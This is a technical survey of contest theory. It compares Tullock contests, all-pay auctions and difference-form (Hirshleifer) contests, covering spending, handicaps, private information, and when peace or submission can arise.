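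Sahm shows that when v2 is less than about 0.28 times v1, total spending peaks at an r below the existence limit, because the favourite's growing advantage discourages the weaker rival even while that rival still makes a profit. With values of 100 and 25, total spending peaks at 20.2 when r is 1.11, barely more than the 20 in the lottery contest. For the same values, an organiser who cares only about the winner's spending would choose an r of 1.19, since a more decisive contest gives more weight to the stronger rival's spending.

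If the organiser can also apply weights, the two aims no longer conflict. The weights keep each rival's chance of winning at one-half, so r can rise to 2 without driving out the weaker rival. Total spending is then (v1 + v2)/2, the same as in the best all-pay auction. The table compares the options for two rivals, where "handicap" means the best set of weights.

| Contest | Total with values of 100 and 50 | Total with values of 100 and 25 |
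|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 33.3 | 20 |
| Lottery contest with handicap | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Tullock contest with the best r | 41.6 | 20.2 |
| Tullock contest with the best r and handicap | 75 | 62.5 |
| All-pay auction | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| All-pay auction with handicap | 75 | 62.5 |

Both theorems are therefore correct. With a handicap, the auction produces more average spending than every lottery contest and the same amount as a Tullock contest with r = 2. Without a handicap, it produces less than a Tullock contest with a well-chosen r, and sometimes less than the lottery contest. At r = 2 the rivals spend exactly 50 and 25 every time, while in the handicapped auction they spend random amounts with those same averages, so an organiser who needs reliable revenue would prefer the Tullock contest.

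Mealem and Nitzan also consider an organiser who cannot weight spending but can tax the prize. If the rivals value the prize at 100 and 50, the organiser could charge the stronger one 25 for winning and pay the weaker one 25 for winning. Both would then value the prize at 75 and each would win half the time, so the tax would cover the subsidy on average. They would spend 75 in total in the auction, the same as with the best weights.

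### When the aim is less waste

Unlike the politician, a court that regards legal fees as waste would want total spending to be low. If that were its only concern, it would choose the lottery contest for claimants with values of 100 and 50, and the auction for claimants with values of 100 and 25.

But it may also matter who wins. Suppose all spending is waste, and society values the land as much as the winner does. The net benefit is the sum of the claimants' payoffs. In the auction this is v1 − v2, which is higher than in the lottery contest whenever v2 is less than half of v1. When v2/v1 is between 0.41 and 0.5, the claimants therefore waste more in the auction, but the net benefit is still higher because the stronger claimant wins the land more often. With values of 100 and 45, the claimants spend 32.6 in the auction and 31 in the lottery contest, but their payoffs add up to 55 in the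 auction and 51.9 in the lottery contest.

The court could avoid all spending by tossing a coin. With values of 100 and 50, the average benefit is then 75, compared with 50 under either contest. Once v1 is more than three times v2, the auction does better than the coin, because giving the land to the claimant who values it less half the time loses more value than the fight does. With values of 100 and 25, the auction yields 75 and the coin toss 62.5.

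Sahm considers a similar choice for a political party that wants to select its strongest candidate without exhausting its funds before the main election. If the party can choose r, it should never set it between the existence limit and 2, because raising r in that range both reduces spending and improves the stronger candidate's chance of winning. The party should raise r to at least 2 or, if saving money matters more, choose a much less decisive contest.

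Mealem and Nitzan warn against considering only who receives the prize, even when the spending consists of bribes, which only transfer wealth. Bribes make the official's position more valuable, so people will spend resources competing for it.

The case for a spending limit also changes when the aim is to reduce waste. With values of 100 and 40, any limit below 14 reduces total spending. But it also reduces the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, so if all spending is waste, only a limit below 5 increases the net benefit. With values of 100 and 25, no limit increases it, because even a coin toss with no spending gives a lower net benefit than the auction. Che and Gale add that the comparison changes if a lobbyist's own value understates what society would gain. Consumers, for example, may lobby too little because each hopes that others will pay. A limit that helps them win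 more often could then be worthwhile even if total spending rises.

A handicap reduces waste if it favours the stronger rival. If the rivals value the prize at 100 and 50, counting the stronger rival's spending double in the auction halves total spending to 18.8 and raises that rival's chance of winning from 75% to 87.5%. The net benefit rises from 50 to 75. However, an official has to know which rival is stronger to set this handicap, and could then simply award that rival the prize.

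## What kind of uncertainty does each model assume?

Luck partly determines who wins a Tullock contest, but not who wins an all-pay auction, where the claimants are uncertain only about each other's spending. In the basic versions of both models, each claimant knows what the land is worth to the other, which real litigants and generals rarely know. Economists have added this uncertainty to both models, but the auction is much easier to solve with it than the Tullock contest is.

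### Luck as noise

Suppose each rival's spending produces a performance, such as the strength of its army on the day, and the best performance wins. Performance is spending multiplied by a random factor θ_i:

performance of rival i = x_i × θ_i

Each rival draws its factor independently from the same distribution. The Tullock function follows if the probability that a factor is at most z is exp(−z^(−r)). The logarithm of performance is then log x_i plus a random term from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use to model extremes such as a year's highest flood.

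To derive the function, raise each performance to the power −r, so that the best performance becomes the smallest number. The probability that rival i's number exceeds s is exp(−x_i^r × s). The same formula describes the wait for an alarm that may ring at any moment, at an average rate of x_i^r per hour. The rival whose alarm rings first wins. Together the alarms ring at a rate of x_1^r + ... + x_n^r, and rival i's alarm contributes x_i^r of that, so the chance that it rings first is

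x_i^r / (x_1^r + ... + x_n^r)

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya credit Hirshleifer and Riley with the first derivation of this kind, for r = 1. Hirshleifer and Riley used a different distribution for the random factor, which also produces the Tullock function when there are two rivals. Jia later proved that with three or more rivals, only the distribution above does so.

A higher exponent r means less noise. If a rival spends the same amount in many contests, the upper quartile of its performance is 4.8 times the lower quartile at r = 1, 2.2 times at r = 2, and only 1.17 times at r = 10. Extreme luck also becomes much rarer. The random factor exceeds 100 about once in a hundred contests at r = 1, but only once in a million at r = 3. As r grows without bound, the random factor approaches 1, so performance approaches spending and the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

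If the noise is added to spending instead of multiplying it, the result is a difference-form contest, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between outlays. Normally distributed noise gives the probit function, which economists use for tournaments between employees. Gumbel noise gives the logistic function, which for two rivals is

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x_1 − x_2)))

where a higher k means less noise. At k = 0.1, a side that spends 20 against 10 wins 73% of the time, and one that spends 200 against 100 wins almost always. In a Tullock contest, these two sides would have the same chance.

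Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that whether more noise reduces spending depends on how one measures noise. They study identical rivals whose performance is effort plus noise. In one example, the noise lies between −1 and 1 and is most often close to zero. In another, it has the same range but is most often close to −1 or 1, which triples its variance. Two or three rivals make the same effort in both cases, but four or more make a greater effort when the variance is higher.

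Extra effort changes the result only when performances are nearly tied. With many rivals, the top performers usually have noise close to 1, so near-ties among them are more common when the noise often takes such values. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that one kind of noise leads to less effort than another, for every number of rivals and division of prizes, only if each pair of its percentiles is at least as far apart as the same pair in the other. Lowering r stretches the noise in the logarithm of performance in this way, so r is a safer measure of noise than variance.

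### Research tournaments, patent races and unknown judges

Fu and Lu derived the Tullock function from a research tournament. A firm that spends x_i makes x_i^r independent attempts at an invention and submits its best one, and the best submission wins. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the attempts. If two firms spend 20 and 10, they make 20 and 10 attempts when r = 1, and 400 and 100 when r = 2. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) recount this argument in *Technologies of Conflict* with r attempts for each firm, but the number has to be x_i^r, because r attempts each would give every firm the same chance of winning.

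In this derivation, r measures returns to scale. Doubling the budget buys twice as many attempts at r = 1 and four times as many at r = 2, though each attempt can be equally uncertain in both cases. A researcher who observes only outlays and outcomes therefore cannot tell whether a high r comes from small noise or from increasing returns.

Baye and Hoppe, whose work Jia and colleagues survey, found similar links to innovation. In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins. If the firms discount the future, delay reduces the value of the prize, and the race becomes a Tullock contest only as the discount rate approaches zero. When firms compete for the best design instead, more attempts also make the winning design more valuable, so the prize grows with total spending.

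The uncertainty can also come from contestants not knowing the decision-maker's taste, even when the decision itself isn't random. Suppose an official's taste is a number t between 0 and 1, which only the official knows, and the two lobbyists consider every number equally likely. The official compares (1 − t) × x_1^r with t × x_2^r and favours the lobbyist with the higher figure. Lobbyist 1 wins if t is below x_1^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r), so that fraction is also Lobbyist 1's chance of winning. Jia and colleagues attribute the argument to Corchón and Dahm, who found that it generally does not extend to three or more rivals.

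A trial can be modeled as either a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction, depending on how the judge decides. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, the judge updates a prior belief using the ratio of the plaintiff's evidence to the defendant's. With an even prior and the simplest weights, the probability the judge assigns to the plaintiff being right equals the plaintiff's share of all the evidence. If the judge rules for the plaintiff with that probability, the trial is a Tullock contest in evidence. If the judge instead rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right, the side with more evidence always wins, and the trial is an all-pay auction.

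### Deriving the function from axioms

Another approach is to list the properties that a success function should have and find out which functions have them. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for both the ratio and difference forms. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, restate the axioms behind the Tullock function:

- Probability: the rivals' chances of winning add up to 1.
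- Marginal effects: a rival that spends more has a better chance.
- Consistency: in a contest among only some of the rivals, their chances stay in the same proportion as in the full contest.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: those chances do not depend on what anyone outside the smaller contest spends.
- Homogeneity: multiplying everyone's spending by the same number changes nobody's chance.
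- Anonymity: rivals that spend the same amount have the same chance.

The first four axioms determine the general form. If we hold one rival's spending fixed, consistency and independence imply that rival i's odds against that rival depend only on i's own spending. We can write these odds as f_i(x_i), so the odds of i against j are f_i(x_i)/f_j(x_j). Since the chances add up to 1, rival i's chance must be f_i(x_i) divided by the sum of all the f_j(x_j).

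Homogeneity makes each f_i a power function. If multiplying all spending by c leaves every rival's odds unchanged, then f_i(cx)/f_i(x) must equal some number g(c) that is the same for every rival and every x. Multiplying by c and then by d is the same as multiplying by cd, so g(cd) = g(c) × g(d). The only increasing functions with this property are powers, c^r, so f_i(x) = a_i × x^r. Anonymity makes all the a_i equal, which gives the Tullock function.

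The logistic function comes from replacing homogeneity with translation invariance, which requires that adding the same amount to everyone's spending leaves each contestant's chance of winning unchanged. The ratio f(x + d)/f(x) then depends only on d, so f must be exponential. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of functions that satisfy a mixture of the two requirements and include both forms as special cases.

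Clark and Riis dropped anonymity in 1998, which leaves the weights a_i in the function:

p_i = a_i × x_i^r / (a_1 × x_1^r + ... + a_n × x_n^r)

At r = 1, a defender with a weight of 3 has an even chance against an attacker with a weight of 1 who spends three times as much.

The all-pay auction satisfies homogeneity and anonymity but not marginal effects. For example, a contestant that raises its spending from 10 to 15 against an opponent's 20 still has no chance of winning.

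The axioms also imply less about two-sided conflicts. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that this kind of proof needs at least three rivals, because consistency and independence rule out very little with only two. Suppose a judge tosses a coin to decide whether to use r = 1 or r = 2. With two rivals, this rule satisfies all six axioms, but no single r reproduces it. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 73% of the time, which fits an r of about 1.46. A side that spends ten times as much wins 95% of the time, which fits an r of about 1.28.

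### Axioms that may fail in a real conflict

Anonymity is the easiest axiom to doubt in a war. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a defender usually has an advantage over an attacker of equal strength. Rai and Sarin consider anonymity better suited to contests in which an administrator decides how to convert spending into chances of winning. In wars, elections and rent seeking, each side has its own methods and skills. Clark and Riis's weights can represent such differences, but a researcher must estimate these extra parameters.

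Independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail when a conflict has more than two sides. If one state's army ties down half of a second state's forces, a third state's odds against the second improve. Alliances and geography often have this effect. Weights cannot fix this because each state has the same weight against every opponent.

Homogeneity implies that two soldiers against one have the same odds as 200,000 against 100,000. It also rules out head starts, such as a reputation that sometimes wins an official's favour without any new spending. Yu replaces homogeneity with a weaker axiom, which requires only that scaling up all spending preserve the relative influence of any two rivals' spending. This adds a constant b_i to each rival's term, making it b_i + a_i × x_i^r. If every a_i, every b_i and r are 1, outlays of 2, 1 and 0 give chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Doubling the outlays changes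 these chances to 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, because head starts matter less when spending is high.

The probability axiom excludes stalemates. Blavatskyy allowed for them by adding a constant to the denominator, which Jia and Skaperdas interpret as the strength of a third party, "Nature", whose victory is a draw. If the constant is 5 and r = 1, two armies of strength 10 each win 40% of the time and draw 20% of the time. Armies of strength 20 would draw only 11% of the time. Jia instead assumed that a side must outperform its rival by some margin to win. In one version, side 1 wins with probability x_1^r / (x_1^r + c × x_2^r), where c is above 1, so equal armies draw equally often whatever their size. Choosing between these forms requires data on actual battles.

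### Private values in the all-pay auction

Another version of the contest has no luck, but each of two claimants knows only its own value for the land. Each believes that the other's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

Write b(v) for the spending of a claimant with value v, and suppose that b rises with v. A claimant that spends b(w) beats every opponent whose value is below w, so it wins with probability w. With value v, it therefore chooses w to maximise

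v × w − b(w)

In equilibrium the best choice must be w = v, so b′(v) = v. A claimant with a value of zero spends nothing, and hence

b(v) = v²/2

This is a pure strategy. With values between 0 and 100, as in the earlier examples, a claimant who values the land at 80 always spends 32 and wins 80% of the time. One who values it at 40 always spends 8 and wins 40% of the time. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, prove that an auction between two rivals has only one equilibrium for a wide class of continuous value distributions, even if the rivals' distributions differ.

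Average spending is 1/6 for each claimant, or 1/3 in total. If the claimants knew each other's values, total spending would average 5/18 over all possible pairs of values, so private information raises spending by a fifth. The claimants are no worse off on average, because the one with the higher value always wins when values are private. This raises the winner's average value from 11/18 to 12/18, which exactly offsets the extra spending.

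Two claimants who value the land equally spend less when neither knows the other's value. If both value it at 40, they spend 16 in total, and each expects a profit. If each knew the other's value, they would spend an average of 40 in total and expect no profit.

To a claimant who knows little about the rival, an all-pay auction can look like a contest with luck, because the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending. But the bigger spender still wins every case in the auction, so court records would show the difference. If the smaller spender wins, that is evidence of luck, a head start or a judge with unknown preferences.

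The method also works for any number of equal rivals. With n rivals and uniform values, a rival with value v spends (n − 1)/n × v^n, and total spending averages (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for five rivals. For three or more unequal rivals, *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that no general formula exists.

### How private information can replace randomising

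Private information offers another interpretation of the mixed strategies in the basic auction. Amann and Leininger consider values for which the probability of a value of at most v is v^k. At k = 1 the values are uniform. As k grows, nearly all values are close to 1, so each claimant knows more and more precisely what the land is worth to the other. The equilibrium spending is

b(v) = k/(k + 1) × v^(k+1)

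The table applies this to values between 0 and 100.

| k | Average value | Highest outlay | Chance that a claimant spends 50 or less | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 33.3 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 59% | 85.3 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 51% | 98.5 |
| Both values known to be 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |

In the last row, each claimant draws its spending at random between 0 and 100. The rows above it approach the same distribution of spending, although no claimant in them randomises. At k = 99, a claimant who values the land at 99 spends 36, and one who values it at 99.9 spends 90. The opponent cannot observe such small differences in value and faces nearly the same odds as against a claimant who draws its spending at random.

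Game theorists call this purification, and John Harsanyi proved a general version of it in 1973. Amann and Leininger show that it holds in the auction whenever both value distributions narrow to the same value. They conclude that full dissipation in the basic model is a limit of partial dissipation in models with private information.

This partly answers Osborne and Rubinstein's doubt that people base deliberate decisions on irrelevant factors, because the value of the land is relevant. But claimants have little reason to respond to it so precisely. At k = 99, the claimant who should spend 36 would lose only about 0.3 on average by spending 90. A small mistake about how much it values the land, or a slight dislike of risk, could easily change its choice.

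### When one rival becomes stronger

As one rival becomes stronger, total spending in the basic auction falls. Kirkegaard shows that private information can reverse this. In his model, the rivals' values have distributions of the same shape, but one runs from 0 to v1 and the other from 0 to v2. The table gives average total spending for uniform distributions with v2 = 100, and for known values of v1 and 100.

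| v1 | Total spending, known values | Total spending, private values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 75 | 43.3 |
| 400 | 62.5 | 48.9 |
| 1,230 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| No limit | 50 | 50 |

With private values, total spending rises until v1 is about 12.3 times v2. If v1 and v2 start out equal, a small increase in v1 makes both rivals spend more on average. The weaker rival may cut back if its value is low, but if its value is close to 100, it was already spending nearly enough to be sure of winning and now has to spend more to keep up.

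Part of this increase comes from the prize being worth more to one rival. If v1 rises and v2 falls by the same small amount, Kirkegaard finds almost no change in total spending. In the uniform case, moving from 100 and 100 to 110 and 90 lowers total spending by about 1%, compared with 18% when the values are known. Private information therefore removes most of the fall in spending that a small inequality would otherwise cause.

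Kirkegaard emphasises that the reversal occurs however little private information there is, as long as every value down to zero remains possible. But for any fixed gap between v1 and v2, total spending approaches its level under known values as the uncertainty disappears. With very little uncertainty, the reversal therefore occurs only when the gap is very small.

### An explicit solution for two rivals

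Amann and Leininger used a differential equation to describe the equilibrium between unequal rivals, but only for smooth distributions. Ding's *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (September 2026) gives a direct formula for any two independent distributions.

Write Q_i(p) for the value at percentile p of rival i's distribution, with p running from 0 to 1. Let S_i(p) be the integral of 1/Q_i from p to 1. Rival 1 at percentile p spends the same as rival 2 at percentile q if

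S_1(p) = S_2(q)

As p rises, rival 1's spending rises at a rate equal to rival 2's value at q, because rival 2 could beat an extra 1% of rival 1's types by spending slightly more, and in equilibrium the extra cost must equal the gain. Adding up these increases gives rival 1's spending, and the same calculation gives rival 2's. If S_1(0) is greater than S_2(0), rival 1 spends nothing below the percentile at which S_1(p) equals S_2(0).

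The formula also covers known values. If rival 1 is known to value the land at 50 and rival 2 at 100, then S_1(p) = (1 − p)/50 and S_2(0) = 1/100. Rival 1 therefore stays out when p is below one-half, which matches the earlier result that it stays out half the time. Its value is the same at every percentile, so p is just a random number that it uses to choose its spending.

Ding also shows when Kirkegaard's reversal can fail. If two rivals' values have the same distribution, making one rival weaker always lowers total spending, but making one stronger can raise or lower it. Suppose both values are uniformly distributed between some minimum and 100, and one rival's whole range then shifts up by a small amount. Ding's formula implies that total spending rises if the minimum is below 50 and falls if it is above 50. A contest in which each lobbyist is sure that a licence is worth at least 80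 to its rival is therefore closer to the basic auction.

A claimant can also be worse off when it is known to be strong. Suppose the first claimant is known to value the land at 200, while the second's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. If the second claimant's value turns out to be 100, its expected payoff is about 21. If its value were known to be 100, its expected payoff would be zero, because the first claimant would bid more aggressively.

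### Private values in a Tullock contest

Luck makes private information much harder to analyse. In the auction, a claimant that spends slightly more gains only against the few opponents it overtakes. In the lottery contest, it improves its chances against every possible opponent. With two equal rivals, the first-order condition is

v × (average of b(w)/(b(v) + b(w))²) = 1

where the average is over the opponent's possible values w. Each condition involves the opponent's whole strategy, and all the conditions must hold at once.

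According to *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017), Fey proved only in 2008 that a lottery contest with private information has a symmetric equilibrium. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) uses Ewerhart's later uniqueness result to develop approximations for rivals with private costs. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, note that existence proofs for pure equilibria cover only r up to 1, and that even in that range nobody has found an equilibrium formula for equal rivals with continuous values.

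A lottery contest between two claimants has a simple solution when each has two possible values. Suppose each claimant values the land at 100 or 50 with equal probability and knows only their own value. Solving the two first-order conditions gives spending of 23.6 for a claimant with the high value and 11.8 for one with the low value, or 35.4 in total on average. Average total spending is the same if the claimants know each other's values. In the all-pay auction, average total spending is 56.3 with known values and 62.5 with private ones. Because there are only two possible values, claimants in the auction have to randomise their spending even when values are private.

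Total spending in lottery contests is not always the same under known and private values. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) cites Wasser's finding that neither always leads to more spending.

When values are continuous, researchers mostly rely on computers to find equilibria. Bichler and colleagues divide the possible values and outlays into 64 points each and let simulated rivals repeatedly adjust their strategies towards higher payoffs. With uniform values and r at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, two equal rivals reach an approximate equilibrium in less than a tenth of a second. When one rival's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2, it takes less than two seconds. The results for r = 1.5 are approximate equilibria of the 64-point version, so they do not prove that the continuous contest has a pure equilibrium.

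*Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* designs a contest with private information whose equilibrium has a simple formula that does not depend on the number of rivals. This is useful for a company that hires online workers and can set the contest's rules, but a war has no organiser to choose them.

Sorokin and Matros replace the Tullock function with a cubic one for two rivals. When each rival knows only its own cost of spending, its equilibrium spending is a linear function of that cost. The effect of this uncertainty depends on one parameter of the cubic function. Uncertainty reduces average spending if extra spending by the leading side makes the other side's spending less effective, as it does in every Tullock contest, and increases average spending if it makes the other side's spending more effective. Sorokin and Matros suggest that the second case can occur in research when the leader's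 discoveries spill over to its competitors. One drawback of the cubic function is that when the rivals' spending is very unequal, a rival can reduce its own chance of winning by spending more.

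## Can either model explain peace or surrender?

Neither model allows two claimants to leave the land uncontested. In an all-pay auction or a decisive Tullock contest, the weaker claimant may stay out with some probability, but never with certainty. Real rivals sometimes leave each other alone or surrender without resisting, so economists have looked for success functions that allow both outcomes.

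### Why someone always spends

In a Tullock contest with any r above zero, a side that spends one cent is certain to beat a side that spends nothing. If two claimants to land worth 100 both spend nothing, either could therefore gain almost 50 by spending a cent, so peace does not last. Surrender fails too, because the other side would cut its spending to a cent, and the side that surrendered would then gain by fighting again. A third or fourth rival can stay out with probability one, but only because two others are still fighting.

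The ratio form rules out both peace and one-sided submission in equilibrium. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called this a crucial flaw because both occur in the world.

The all-pay auction rules out peace for the same reason, but it comes closer to explaining surrender. The weaker claimant spends nothing 75% of the time when the two claimants value the prize at 100 and 25, and 99% of the time when they value it at 100 and 1. But the stronger claimant always spends something, because it cannot know whether it will face an opponent.

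### Making the gap count instead of the ratio

Hirshleifer's alternative was the logistic function described earlier, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between outlays and a higher k means less noise. At k = 0.04, a side that spends nothing against an outlay of 50 still wins 12% of the time. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. It can then make sense to surrender even to an opponent that nobody can appease, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes the victor substantial resources.

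He also wanted an extra soldier to matter most when the armies are equal, because Dupuy's study of Second World War combat found the largest effect close to equality. In a Tullock contest, the return to an extra soldier peaks before equality, when an army is 58% of the enemy's size at r = 2 and 79% at r = 3. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proves that no smooth function of the ratio that treats both sides alike can put the peak at equality. Near equality, a 1% increase in an army's size has about the same effect whether the army is slightly smaller or slightly larger than the enemy's. But one more soldier is a smaller percentage of the larger army, so the return per soldier is already falling at equality.

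Under the logistic function, an extra unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning at the rate

k × p_1 × p_2

The marginal effect of spending on the probability of winning is greatest when the outlays are equal, where it is k/4. A rival that values the prize at 4/k or less therefore cannot gain by spending, whatever the other side does. If both rivals value it this little, the only equilibrium is peace.

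In Hirshleifer's first example, k = 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100, which is exactly 4/k. Spending an extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, which is worth no more than the unit spent, so both spend nothing and each has an expected payoff of 50. They would also stay at peace over a smaller prize. In a lottery contest, rivals fight over any prize, however small. Two rivals would each spend 0.25 on a prize worth 1.

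In his second example, one side values the prize at 400, while the other still values it at 100 and spends nothing. The stronger side spends until k × p_1 × p_2 × 400 = 1. It spends 65.8 in total and has a 93.3% chance of winning. The table compares both examples with the lottery contest and the auction.

| | Lottery contest | All-pay auction (averages) | Logistic, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, values 100 and 100 | 25 each | 50 each | 0 each |
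| Payoffs, values 100 and 100 | 25 each | 0 each | 50 each |
| Spending, values 400 and 100 | 64 and 16 | 50 and 12.5 | 65.8 and 0 |
| Payoffs, values 400 and 100 | 256 and 4 | 300 and 0 | 307.4 and 6.7 |

Surrender lasts in the second example because the stronger side has a reason to keep spending. If it cut its spending to a cent, as it would in a Tullock contest, it would win only about half the time. The model therefore describes submission to a large army that the stronger side must still pay for.

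### Why two unequal sides cannot both choose a fixed outlay

If both sides spent a fixed positive amount, the last unit would have to be worth exactly 1 to each of them:

k × p_1 × p_2 × v_1 = 1 and k × p_1 × p_2 × v_2 = 1

Under the logistic function, an extra unit of spending always improves one side's chance of winning as much as it would the other's, whatever each has spent, so both sides' first-order conditions can hold only if v_1 = v_2. In a Tullock contest, an extra unit raises side i's chance at the rate r × p_1 × p_2 / x_i, so the stronger side can spend more until its return falls to the level its condition requires.

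If both sides value the prize equally, at more than 4/k, the conditions can hold only when one side outspends the other. The side that spends less is then at a local minimum of its payoff and would gain by raising or lowering its spending, so this is not an equilibrium either.

Hirshleifer noted that this result depends on each unit of effort costing the same. Suppose instead that each unit costs more than the last, so that x units cost x²/40. With values of 100 and 50 and k = 0.04, the two sides choose about 19.3 and 9.6 units, and neither wants to change. But these costs also rule out peace. Peace in Hirshleifer's model requires the first unit to be too expensive to be worth buying, and here it costs almost nothing.

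Other functions of the difference can produce pure equilibria in which both sides spend, even without rising costs. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) finds such equilibria between rivals who spend money to persuade an audience. With one of the paper's functions, a rival's best outlay does not depend on what the other spends.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

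Hirshleifer showed that the logistic contest has only mixed equilibria when both values are high and fairly close, but he did not work them out. Ewerhart proves that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium with logistic noise, normal noise and many other smooth kinds, and sorts the equilibria into four types. The table gives an example of each type at k = 0.04, calculated from the equilibrium conditions.

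| Values | Type | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | Peace | Spends nothing | Spends nothing |
| 400 and 100 | Submission | Spends 65.8 | Spends nothing |
| 400 and 150 | Insurgency | Spends 79.4 | Spends nothing (81%) or 112.3 (19%) |
| 150 and 150 | War | Spends nothing (45%) or 64.4 (55%) | The same |

When the stronger side's value is 400, the weaker side submits if its own value is below about 137. Between 100 and 137, it would fight an unarmed opponent, but the stronger side's army of 65.8 deters it. Ewerhart calls this preinsurgency. Above 137, an army of that size no longer deters an attack, and the stronger side raises its spending just enough to make the weaker side indifferent between attacking and staying out.

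If the stronger side's value then rises from 400 to 600, the weaker side attacks in about 2% of plays instead of 19%, but each attack is as large as before. The name "insurgency" fits only loosely, because the weaker side outspends its opponent by more than 40% when it attacks, which few real insurgents can do.

In a war, both sides randomise. *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) shows that two equal rivals always have exactly one equilibrium, in which each chooses from a finite list of amounts that includes zero. In the example with values of 150, both happen to spend nothing in about 20% of plays, which never happens with two rivals in a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

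The classification also predicts how better weapons affect a conflict. If each side's spending becomes 50% more effective, the peaceful rivals who both value the prize at 100 behave as if it were worth 150, and peace turns into war. Each spends about 43 in 55% of plays, and its expected payoff falls from 50 to 26.5. In a Tullock contest, the same improvement would have no effect, because the ratio between the armies would stay the same.

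Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry often cause conflict and only occasionally end it. A large enough advantage for one side can turn war into submission, and he gives the atomic bomb in 1945 as an example. He also cites the nightly ceasefire in the Trojan War as a case where greater uncertainty brought peace. He uses these cases as illustrations and does not test the model against data on when wars begin or end.

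### The straight-line version and the all-pay auction

Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, use a simpler function, in which the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the gap:

p_1 = 1/2 + s × (x_1 − x_2)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. At s = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and as s grows without bound it becomes the all-pay auction. Equilibrium spending approaches the auction's as well.

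Each extra unit of spending raises a side's probability of winning by s, so a side that values the prize at less than 1/s spends nothing. At s = 0.01, this limit is 100, the same as for the logistic function at k = 0.04. If the two sides value the prize at 400 and 80, the stronger side spends 50, just enough to be certain of winning, and the weaker side spends nothing and gets nothing. A side may therefore surrender even if it keeps none of the prize, although Hirshleifer's account might suggest otherwise. It is enough that a small army achieves little and that the stronger side needs a large one to be sure of winning.

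Ewerhart finds that insurgency can occur in this version only if the weaker side's value is exactly 1/s. If both values are above 1/s, both sides randomise. The insurgency result therefore depends on the shape of the noise, while peace and submission appear in both versions.

Peace becomes rare as either contest becomes more decisive. At k = 0.4, two rivals stay at peace only if neither values the prize at more than 10. Ewerhart shows that when there is very little noise, the expected payoffs approach v1 − v2 and zero, as in the all-pay auction.

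### More than two rivals

Peace is an equilibrium for any number of rivals if none of them values the prize at more than 4/k, because an extra unit of spending never raises a rival's chance of winning by more than k/4. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find that at most one rival spends anything when noise is high or intermediate. When there is little noise, there can be many equilibria, and some rivals may be certain to spend nothing.

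*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) finds that once the noise is low enough, each rival either sometimes spends close to the second-highest value any rival places on the prize or never spends anything. Anyone who values the prize at less than that drops out. If one rival values the prize more than all the others, the probability that none of the others spends anything approaches (v1 − v2)/v1 as the noise shrinks, where v1 and v2 are the highest and second-highest values. This is the same probability as in the all-pay auction.

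Identical rivals can also divide into fighters and bystanders. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to a prize of 100, three equal rivals compete at k = 0.0812. Two of them spend 62.8 with probability 42%, 31.3 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. The third never spends anything, because it would have to beat two armed opponents. The two fighters together spend more than the prize is worth in about 17% of plays, but their expected payoffs are still about 14 each, compared with 6 for the bystander.

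### A ratio rule with a head start

The ratio form can also allow peace if spending nothing leaves some chance of winning. In Yu's function, each rival has a head start b_i that it does not have to pay for. Take the simplest case, with two rivals, r = 1 and the same head start b for both:

p_1 = (b + x_1) / (2b + x_1 + x_2)

A lottery contest can produce peace if each side starts with enough free tickets. With no free tickets, two rivals would each buy 25 tickets for a prize of 100. With 10 free tickets each, they buy only 15 more, and with 25 or more they buy none. In general, peace is an equilibrium whenever each side starts with at least V/4 free tickets, where V is the value of the prize.

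Surrender is possible too. If the rivals value the prize at 100 and 50, both spend something when b is below about 11, only the stronger one spends when b is between 11 and 25, and neither spends when b is 25 or above. At b = 15, the stronger rival spends 8.7 and wins 61% of the time, so the weaker one wins 39% of the time without spending anything. This weakens Hirshleifer's case for the logistic function. He objects to giving an unarmed side no chance at all, but a small change to the ratio form gives that side a chance and still allows two unequal sides to fight with fixed outlays.

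Peace requires both sides to have a head start. If only one of two equal rivals has 25 free tickets, that rival spends nothing, but the other spends 25 to match them.

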